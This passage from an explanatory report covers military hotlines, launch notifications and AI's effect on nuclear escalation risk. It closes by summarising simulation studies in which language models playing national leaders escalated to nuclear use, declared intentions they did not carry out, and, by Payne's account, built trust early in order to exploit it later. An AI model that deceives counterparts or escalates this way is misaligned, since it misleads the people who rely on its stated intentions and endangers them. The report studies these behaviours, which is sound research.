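The Pentagon set up a similar line with Russia's Defence Ministry on 1 March 2022, a week after the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022 an American official said the United States had used it only once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure. American and Russian pilots were not both flying over Ukraine, so the two militaries had less to discuss each day than they did in Syria.

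In October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his American, British and French counterparts to say that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. The three governments publicly rejected the claim and said Russia might be looking for an excuse to escalate. The calls at least allowed them to tell Shoigu directly that they would not accept the excuse.

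### What still worked after New START

The routine US-Russian measures continued after the treaty ended. In June 2026 Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said the hotlines were working. Vesti also quotes him as saying that the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remain in place and that Russia does not intend to dismantle them.

| US-Russian measure | Date agreed | Position in 2026 |
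|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow link | 1963 | Working, according to Ryabkov in June |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | 1972 | Neither country has announced a withdrawal |
| Launch notices | 1988 | Still exchanged, according to Russia's Foreign Ministry in August |
| Notice of major strategic exercises | 1989 | Russia says it will keep it |
| High-level military dialogue | Broken off in 2021 | The two sides agreed in February to restore it |
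| Talks on strategic stability | Last regular round in 2021 | None under way, according to Ryabkov in June |

Most of this comes from Russian statements, which are fairly believable because Washington knows whether it is receiving notices and could easily expose a false claim.

On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, US European Command announced that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, which had stopped shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. The dialogue keeps senior officers in regular contact, but it doesn't replace talks about arms limits. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, Ryabkov said that American officials had signalled some interest in discussing strategic stability, but that full talks would require a change in US policy towards Russia.

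Both governments defend the principle of staying in touch. RIA Novosti reports that in July the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two countries had kept in contact during the tensest moments of the Cold War, which helped prevent a catastrophe.

Russia and NATO have less contact. Jared Kushner, an American envoy, said in November that after the war in Ukraine the two would need emergency hotlines that nobody could cut off, and a way to avoid surprise troop movements. Kommersant reported his remarks alongside a February statement by Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, that military hotlines with NATO still exist. Both men could be right if the hotlines exist but officers don't use them to explain what their troops are doing.

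### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

On paper, the United States and China have many of the same kinds of channels. In 1998 they agreed on a presidential hotline and on yearly talks about safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014.

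China has often declined to use its hotlines with the United States when something went wrong. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and the damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official with authority. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that calls on the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

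In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. Six months later the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused, saying Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere" for a call.

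In November 2023, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to restore the military channels. The two countries' top officers spoke that December. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime talks in April, and senior commanders responsible for the western Pacific spoke in September.

China has sometimes found a call useful. In October 2020, and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence had shown Chinese officials were worried about an attack. His assurance alone was weak evidence, because a country planning to attack would have said the same thing. But China could also watch for American preparations and would have seen none.

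### Safety equipment or a reward

American officials think the channels are especially important when relations are bad, because a collision is then most likely to turn into a crisis. Chinese officials have tended to see military talks as part of a wider relationship, which the United States damages when it arms Taiwan or imposes sanctions. China refused Austin's request to meet its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in Singapore in June 2023, when Li was under American sanctions.

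Beijing also worries that the channels make risky American operations easier. Chinese critics compare them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Suppose 1,000 close encounters a year lead to two crises. If a better channel halves the risk in each encounter, but the United States feels safer and doubles its patrols, there will still be two crises a year, and China will have twice as many American ships and aircraft near its coast. At the Singapore conference, Li said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

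The argument is coherent, but withholding talks did not achieve much, since American patrols continued while the channels were closed. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Chinese theory could still be right, because the United States might have patrolled even more with better channels, but the continued patrols suggest that it was willing to run the risk without them.

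Chinese officials may also decline a call, however good the equipment, because the person answering has no authority to make decisions. An officer who speaks before the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position takes a personal risk, and leaving the call unanswered gives the leaders time to agree.

### The memorandum of 2026

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed on a separate channel for incidents involving AI. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), describes the Chinese statement as light on details and quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level talks as an attempt to make stability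 depend less on the two leaders.

American and Chinese officials held their fourth working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the American account, which covers practical steps to reduce risk, additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. According to *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (Global Times, 2026), China's Defence Ministry also spoke of avoiding miscalculation, but it asked the United States to "properly manage differences" and carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Beijing thus presented the talks partly as a product of the leaders' relationship, even in a month when relations were good.

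Work on the memorandum has moved slowly. In mid-November, the Russian magazine Profile cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were delaying it and that negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit. Maritime officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the summit, and reviewed how the two sides had followed the 2014 rules. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) gives the results of that meeting but does not mention a signed memorandum. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said, much as Americans do, that the talks could reduce miscalculation and keep an unexpected incident from escalating.

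Notification rules still have a gap for missile launches. China tested a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific in July 2026, and in August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. They asked that the notice include the class of missile, the planned time, the launch area and the direction, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (俄羅斯衛星通訊社, *美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報*, 2026). They also urged states to follow the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement on missile restraint and launch notices.

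China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had never joined the Hague Code and had told the United States and others about the test in advance as a gesture of goodwill. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) also reports his complaint that the United States tests far more missiles than China. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the joint statement hypocritical and politically motivated, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). RT reports that Russia rejected the call as legally unsound, but said the call was not aimed at Russia because Russia already exchanges notices with the United States.

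China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a formal agreement since 2009, so it has no general objection to the practice. It is obliged to notify Russia, a friendly power, but it notifies the United States only voluntarily and can stop doing so.

### Why these measures outlast treaties

The Incidents at Sea agreement was signed one day before the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement, and it has outlasted both, as well as New START. Hotlines and launch notices have also continued through wars and changes of government.

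Several features help explain this. A launch notice reveals little that satellites would not show a day later, so it hardly raises the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A telephone line costs almost nothing. Pilots and sailors benefit the same day, whereas a weapons limit pays off only if states show restraint over many years. Governments brought these measures into force without a vote in the US Senate, where SALT II stalled.

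In 2023 Russia stopped sending New START notifications, which disclosed the movements of individual missiles and bombers, but kept sending launch notices. Bad relations alone cannot explain the difference, because the war, the leaders and the risk reduction centres were the same for both. The launch notices revealed less and reduced the risk that the United States would misread a Russian test. Russia may also have kept them because ending them would have gained it no leverage over Ukraine.

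The explanation fits the channels that China cut in 2022 less well. They too cost little, revealed little and needed no ratification, but they did not benefit both sides equally. American and Soviet warships endangered each other across the world's oceans, whereas most risky US-Chinese encounters take place near China, where the United States wants to operate safely and China wants it to leave. North Korea had even less to lose when it stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023.

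A channel that demands little of either side can therefore be easy to abandon as well as easy to keep. It is likely to last when losing it would immediately cause problems for each side, and China's need for one may grow as its navy operates farther from home and meets American ships near Guam and Alaska. Daily use also helps. Operators test the Washington-Moscow link every hour, so each side would quickly notice if the other stopped answering. Washington and Beijing could write a similar routine into their memorandum, with regular test calls and named duty officers authorized to acknowledge a message before their leaders have decided how to reply.

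## How military AI changes the risk of escalation

Armed forces in 2026 use AI mainly to sort sensor data, suggest targets, steer uncrewed vehicles and attack or defend computer networks. Each of these uses can change what leaders believe in a crisis and how long they have to act, even though none gives a machine authority over nuclear weapons.

### AI in nuclear command and control

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of nuclear command and control from an official American review: warning of an attack, planning, bringing the president and advisers together, transmitting orders and managing the forces. A government could use AI in all five and still have a person decide whether to launch.

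*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American warning systems already detect and track possible launches partly automatically. But *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. It mentions progress in one area, protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of AI from the company Anthropic in areas including nuclear weapons. The hint doesn't show what the AI did, and using it to order spare parts would be much less worrying than using it to judge whether an alarm is real.

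China publishes less about its nuclear command than the United States does. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) therefore relies heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 describes work on early warning, command and rapid response, but such official documents give few operational details.

Russia inherited a partly automatic nuclear launch system, known as Perimeter or the "dead hand", from the Soviet Union. Once officers had switched it on in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a crew in a bunker. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. Such a system can steady a crisis, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths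 have less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm. If a government removed the crew, however, a sensor error could start a nuclear war. An article in War on the Rocks treats automated launch by a country like Russia as a serious possibility, but no public evidence shows that any state has fully automated the launch decision.

### What "human in the loop" means

Governments usually promise to keep a human "in the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person in the loop must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve its actions. The positions below come from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

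| Country | Recent official position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human stays in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use (May 2026) | How far software may filter the information before a person sees it |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, under strict oversight by top leaders (2026) | What counts as a decisive role; Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements |
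| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility and control all "relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) | Which systems are relevant, and whether warning and planning count |

The American promise is the broadest of the three because it covers both the information that reaches the president and the order the president gives. Xi and Biden's joint promise in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress has added that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, which also concerns the order more than the information behind it.

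A person in the loop may still have no way to catch a machine's mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning of an American missile attack, and ground radars had detected nothing. If an AI program had merged the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, he would still have been in the loop, but he would have had nothing to check the warning against. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

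The United States also applies a looser standard, "human judgement", to conventional weapons. Saalman thinks this could complicate the rules for systems with both nuclear and conventional roles.

### Warning and decision support

A warning system turns satellite and radar signals into a judgement that leaders can act on. AI can compare more signals than a duty officer can, and faster. If software saves five minutes of a missile's half-hour flight, a president can use them to wait for data from another sensor or contact Moscow. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists longer decision time and de-escalation among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk. Some Chinese scholars agree. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information.

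More accurate warning can also make a leader more willing to launch. Suppose the sensor described earlier, which detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one, is used in a tense period when the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each day. A million such days would bring 990 detected attacks and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have a 50% chance of being real. A leader who launches only when that chance is above 80% would wait. If AI then removed 90% of the false alarms, an alarm would have a 91% chance of being real, and the same leader would launch on every alarm, including the roughly 100 that were still false.

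Those figures hold only if the software works as well in a crisis as it did in tests. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to rely on simulations and missile tests. If the software removed no false alarms in a crisis, a leader would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real when the true figure was 50%.

Relying too much on a machine is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes between failing to act because the machine gave no alert and acting on its bad advice. People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

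A case of people acting on a chatbot's mistake came to light in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an American intelligence report from that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it. Officials called off the operation when they found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

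CNN had four anonymous sources, one of whom said the flawed intelligence report "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The claim about war is one person's opinion, and a boarding might have led to no more than a diplomatic protest. The check also caught the error, though late. But the case shows that an AI error can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation even when nuclear command uses no AI.

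Analysts made serious mistakes before they had chatbots. Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) reports that Chinese internet users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failings, and recalled the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI worsens analysts' existing faults by making it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

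Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on what armed forces do with the time it saves. The American Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Before 2026, about 20 people in one army unit used it to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war with Iran, it reportedly did work for commanders in minutes that used to take hours or days.

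The United States seems to have used much of that speed to strike more targets. Keating reports that it hit about 1,000 on the first day of the war, including a school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Outdated data probably caused the school strike, and it is still unclear how much Maven contributed. A military that uses AI's speed this way against a nuclear power will lose much of the extra time that makes AI attractive for nuclear warning.

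### Finding hidden forces

A mobile missile launcher survives because an attacker doesn't know where it is. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and its enemy destroys every one that it locates. If the enemy has a 50% chance of locating each launcher, about 50 survive, but if the chance rises to 90%, only about 10 survive.

The defender can respond with decoys. Each warhead in the table is assumed to destroy what it is aimed at. In the last two rows, the attacker has only 200 warheads for the task.

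| What the attacker's search can do | Launchers destroyed | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|
| Locate half the launchers | 50 | 50 |
| Locate 90% of the launchers | 90 | 10 |
| Locate 90% of the launchers and of 300 identical-looking decoys | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with AI that rejects 80% of the decoys it finds but also 10% of the launchers | 81 | 19 |

In the third row, the attacker finds 360 objects, only a quarter of them real, and can hit 200. In the fourth, the AI reduces the list to 135, so the attacker has more warheads than targets. The defender could then build better decoys or use tunnels. Moving the launchers also helps, because a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour.

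Average detection rates hide the effect of correlated errors. If an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding each launcher, independent of the others, its chance of finding all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. Suppose instead that the search still averages 90%, but finds 99% of the launchers on nine days in ten and only 9% on the tenth, when bad weather or a new camouflage defeats it everywhere. The attacker then has about a one-in-three chance of finding every launcher and a one-in-ten chance of missing about 91 of them. The risk of facing 91 launchers should deter a cautious attacker, but the defender still has to worry about losing all of them, especially if the attacker can tell when the search is working well and wait for such a day to strike.

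China has particular reason to worry about its launchers. Its missile submarines are much noisier than American and Russian ones, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, and American forces could probably confine them to waters near China. If AI raised an enemy's chance of finding each launcher from 0.5 to 0.9, China would need 500 launchers instead of 100 to expect 50 to survive. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that states could start arms races by adding nuclear weapons to make up for a rival's better reconnaissance.

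Better tracking could also speed up a crisis. As Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack would require little searching. Tracking matters once the launchers have dispersed. Even if AI can find most of them on the road, they are still safer there than in a garrison whose location is known. The defender therefore has a reason to disperse them early, which the other side may interpret as preparation to attack.

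AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker who can locate a rival's launchers must also destroy its submarines and prevent it from launching on warning, all at the same time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) add in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technology could help defenders deceive an attacker, detect an attack and keep communicating. No public evidence shows that any state can continuously track most of a major rival's dispersed launchers. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire.

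### Uncrewed and autonomous vehicles

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by phone the next day, and the United States did not retaliate.

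Uncrewed vehicles also reduce the pressure to shoot first. In Schelling's story, the householder and the burglar may fire because each fears being shot. The owner of an uncrewed boat can order it to hold its fire even under attack, which would be much harder to ask of a crew.

But states may also be more willing to attack a drone because no crew is at risk. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, an Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American aircraft flying near it. This restraint suggests that having a crew on board gives an aircraft some protection. If states attack uncrewed vehicles more readily, there may be more incidents, even if each is less dangerous.

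The drones in both incidents had human pilots on the ground, so the incidents are weak evidence about vehicles that choose their own actions. If an autonomous boat rams a warship, the boat's owner may have ordered the attack. The software may also have failed or reacted to a situation its designers had not foreseen, or a hacker may have taken control. The warship's captain can't tell which, and at first the owner may not know either. The owner could release the boat's data to show that nobody gave the order, but the data might also reveal how to defeat the rest of the fleet. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in weapons inspections.

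China and the United States are both developing such vehicles. Saalman lists Chinese uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines, and American AI-piloted aircraft that could support nuclear platforms. Keating reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in late September 2026. A government that uses an uncrewed vessel to follow a missile submarine may classify the vessel as conventional and can therefore allow it more autonomy, but the submarine's government would see it as a threat to its second-strike force.

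### Cyber operations and shared networks

AI became much better in 2026 at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Attackers can use this ability to break into military networks, and defenders can use it to find and fix the weaknesses first. Which side gains more will depend partly on how quickly a military can fix software that has to run without interruption.

The United States is bringing its nuclear and conventional networks closer together. Its plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control would connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to sort and analyse the data. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Hays notes that the United States is also replacing old analogue equipment in its nuclear system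 with digital technology, which can be faster and more resilient but has new weaknesses. Some communications satellites already serve both nuclear and conventional forces, but the public record does not show how far the networks overlap.

Suppose China breaks into an American network for conventional forces during a crisis over Taiwan and reaches equipment that also carries nuclear orders. It may only want to read messages about ship movements. But spying and sabotage can begin with the same kind of access, so American officials may suspect the first stage of an attack on their nuclear forces. They might raise the alert level or authorize commanders to launch if communications fail. China would see the response but might not know that its intrusion had caused it.

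A secret intrusion can also encourage both sides to stand firm. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems. The attacker can't reveal its advantage without losing it, because the defender would repair the weakness. Both governments may then expect to win, which makes a settlement harder to reach.

Integration can be stabilizing if it gives a president more ways to send an order. If an attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each of five independent routes, it has only a 59% chance of cutting them all. A leader who expects orders to get through has less reason to launch early. But if all five routes use the same faulty software, one successful attack could disable them together, and the chance of losing all five returns to 90%. Whether the American plan helps therefore depends on how independent its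 routes are, which outsiders cannot check.

### Why bad relations make the risks worse

When relations are bad, governments face more pressure to deploy AI quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states in a race accept less safety in return for an advantage. The paper is about AI that could match people at every mental task, but states face a similar temptation with warning software and autonomous boats. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If they stop after 300, they can rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 100 with the same confidence.

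Commanders have their own reason to want reliable software, since a faulty system can lose a battle, but they may discover the faults too late. Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the system after the Minab strike so that it would recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. In a crisis between nuclear powers, there may be no chance to make such a correction after the first mistake.

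Distrust also leads officials to assume the worst about systems they cannot inspect. A satellite can count silos, but it can't show how well software finds launchers or whether a drone needs permission to fire. In its 2025 white paper, China promised human control over "relevant weapons systems" but did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, as it had in its 2024 statement with the United States. China may only have returned to its older wording, but an American planner who expects the worst could read the change as a retreat. A Chinese planner could be equally suspicious of American plans to merge nuclear and conventional networks.

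Governments with few working contacts also have more trouble explaining an accident. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, the United States would have had to tell China that an analyst had trusted a chatbot. China could easily have taken this true explanation for an excuse. The United States could have supported it by sharing the intelligence report and the chatbot's answers, but would have been reluctant to because those records might also have revealed how its intelligence services watch Chinese ships.

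## What experiments show about people and AI models in simulated crises

No government has yet faced a nuclear crisis with AI models advising both sides, so researchers study simulated crises. People or AI models read about a confrontation and choose what a government should do next. Researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one detail, such as whether a downed aircraft had a pilot, to see whether the choices change.

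In a simulation, nobody dies when a player orders a nuclear strike, and the designer invents the scenario, lists the available actions and decides what counts as winning. Simulations are therefore much better at showing whether a detail changes players' choices, and in which direction, than at showing how often real leaders would start a nuclear war.

Wording can also change the results a good deal, at least for AI models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each model in turn played all eight imaginary countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly.

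Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with a small model. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the countries averaged 6.37. They then added fewer than 50 words to the instructions, telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting. The average fell to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and the instruction helps only if the user wants restraint.

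### Three models play national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate game for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary countries in the game resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other has a larger army and 347 warheads.

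In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. Both sides moved at once, so neither saw the other's declaration before acting. The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, 11 applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

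The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level. The last column covers all its turns.

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Full nuclear war | Actions that matched declared intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
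| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |

Payne reports that 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. The true share may be a little lower, because this count includes every action scored at or above a limited strike, and some of those only threaten cities. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the game's random accidents made its chosen action more extreme.

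No model chose any of the eight concessions. The rules help explain this, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. A side that made a concession usually lost territory and got nothing in return, whereas a real government might save its cities by making one. The result shows that the models followed the game's incentives, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to compromise in a real crisis.

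Nuclear moves, including signals and threats, led the rival to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and made matters worse. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. In 1967, by contrast, President Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*.

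Payne also argues that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at nuclear levels they were usually more aggressive than it had announced. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the declared one, so announcing military exercises (40) and then launching a full-scale assault (80) is a match. At nuclear levels, a single step up usually adds 100 points or more, which counts as a mismatch.

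### One game, and the effect of deadlines

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the instructions said that the enemy was trying to overthrow the government and that the game would end after 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was losing territory as the deadline approached.

- **Turn 17:** GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so.
- **Turn 18:** It announced a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but carried out only a conventional assault.
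- **Turn 19:** It announced and chose several nuclear strikes on military targets. Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing its rival's record of doing less than it said. An accident then turned the strikes into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities, which ended the game.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The final move can be explained without this. GPT-5.2's declaration on turn 19 matched its choice, and it said it made that choice because it was behind on territory and had almost no time left.

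Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall among the deadline games only about 3% of the time. Its median highest score per game rose from 175 without a deadline, the score for moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900 with one, which lies between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one.

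The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline, because each deadline came with its own story. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mineral deposits, where the instructions described no threat to its survival. Its stated reason was that there was "no future turn to recover". Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also cheat when they know a round is the last, but real crises rarely have a known last round. A government that used nuclear weapons on the final day of an ultimatum could still face retaliation the next day.

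### Did the models copy their training texts?

Language models learn from text that includes Cold War strategy books and novels in which crises end in nuclear war, so a critic could say that the models in Payne's simulations were only imitating those texts. The briefings encouraged this by describing one leader as unpredictable and dramatic. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its unpredictability was a tool.

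Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive habits in both roles. The three models also behaved very differently from one another, though they read the same briefings. If they had been copying the Cold War, they should have managed their crises carefully and avoided nuclear use.

These replies show that the briefings did not determine the outcome, but they do not rule out that the models were imitating their training texts. Three companies' models could have learned different habits from similar texts, and Cold War fiction and war plans describe many nuclear strikes, although none took place during the Cold War. For a government that asks a model for advice, though, where a habit came from matters less than whether it affects the answer.

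### Models as advisers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, told models to act as advisers instead of leaders. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build a first nuclear weapon. Varying the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 questions, and each of eight models answered every question five times.

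Jensen and colleagues measured how often each model recommended each option, since the benchmark has no correct answers. They gave every scenario equal weight and shuffled the options each time because models can favour a particular place in a list. In crisis scenarios, the options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. In arms control scenarios, the only options were to cooperate or not.

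| Model | Recommended nuclear threat or use | Declined arms control | Same answer all five times, escalation | Same answer all five times, arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 54% | 47% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 53% | 25% | 57% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 41% | 49% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 69% | 72% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 72% | 31% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 44% | 47% | 63% |
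| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 48% | 36% | 49% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 52% | 37% | 63% |

Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. When asked about building a first nuclear weapon, the models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

The models were often inconsistent. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five staff officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one will get that recommendation. That officer may not know that the others got different advice.

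The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on alarming language. On average, they recommended nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear policy rather than bias, and some answers for China cited its no-first-use pledge. Adding sentences that said national survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

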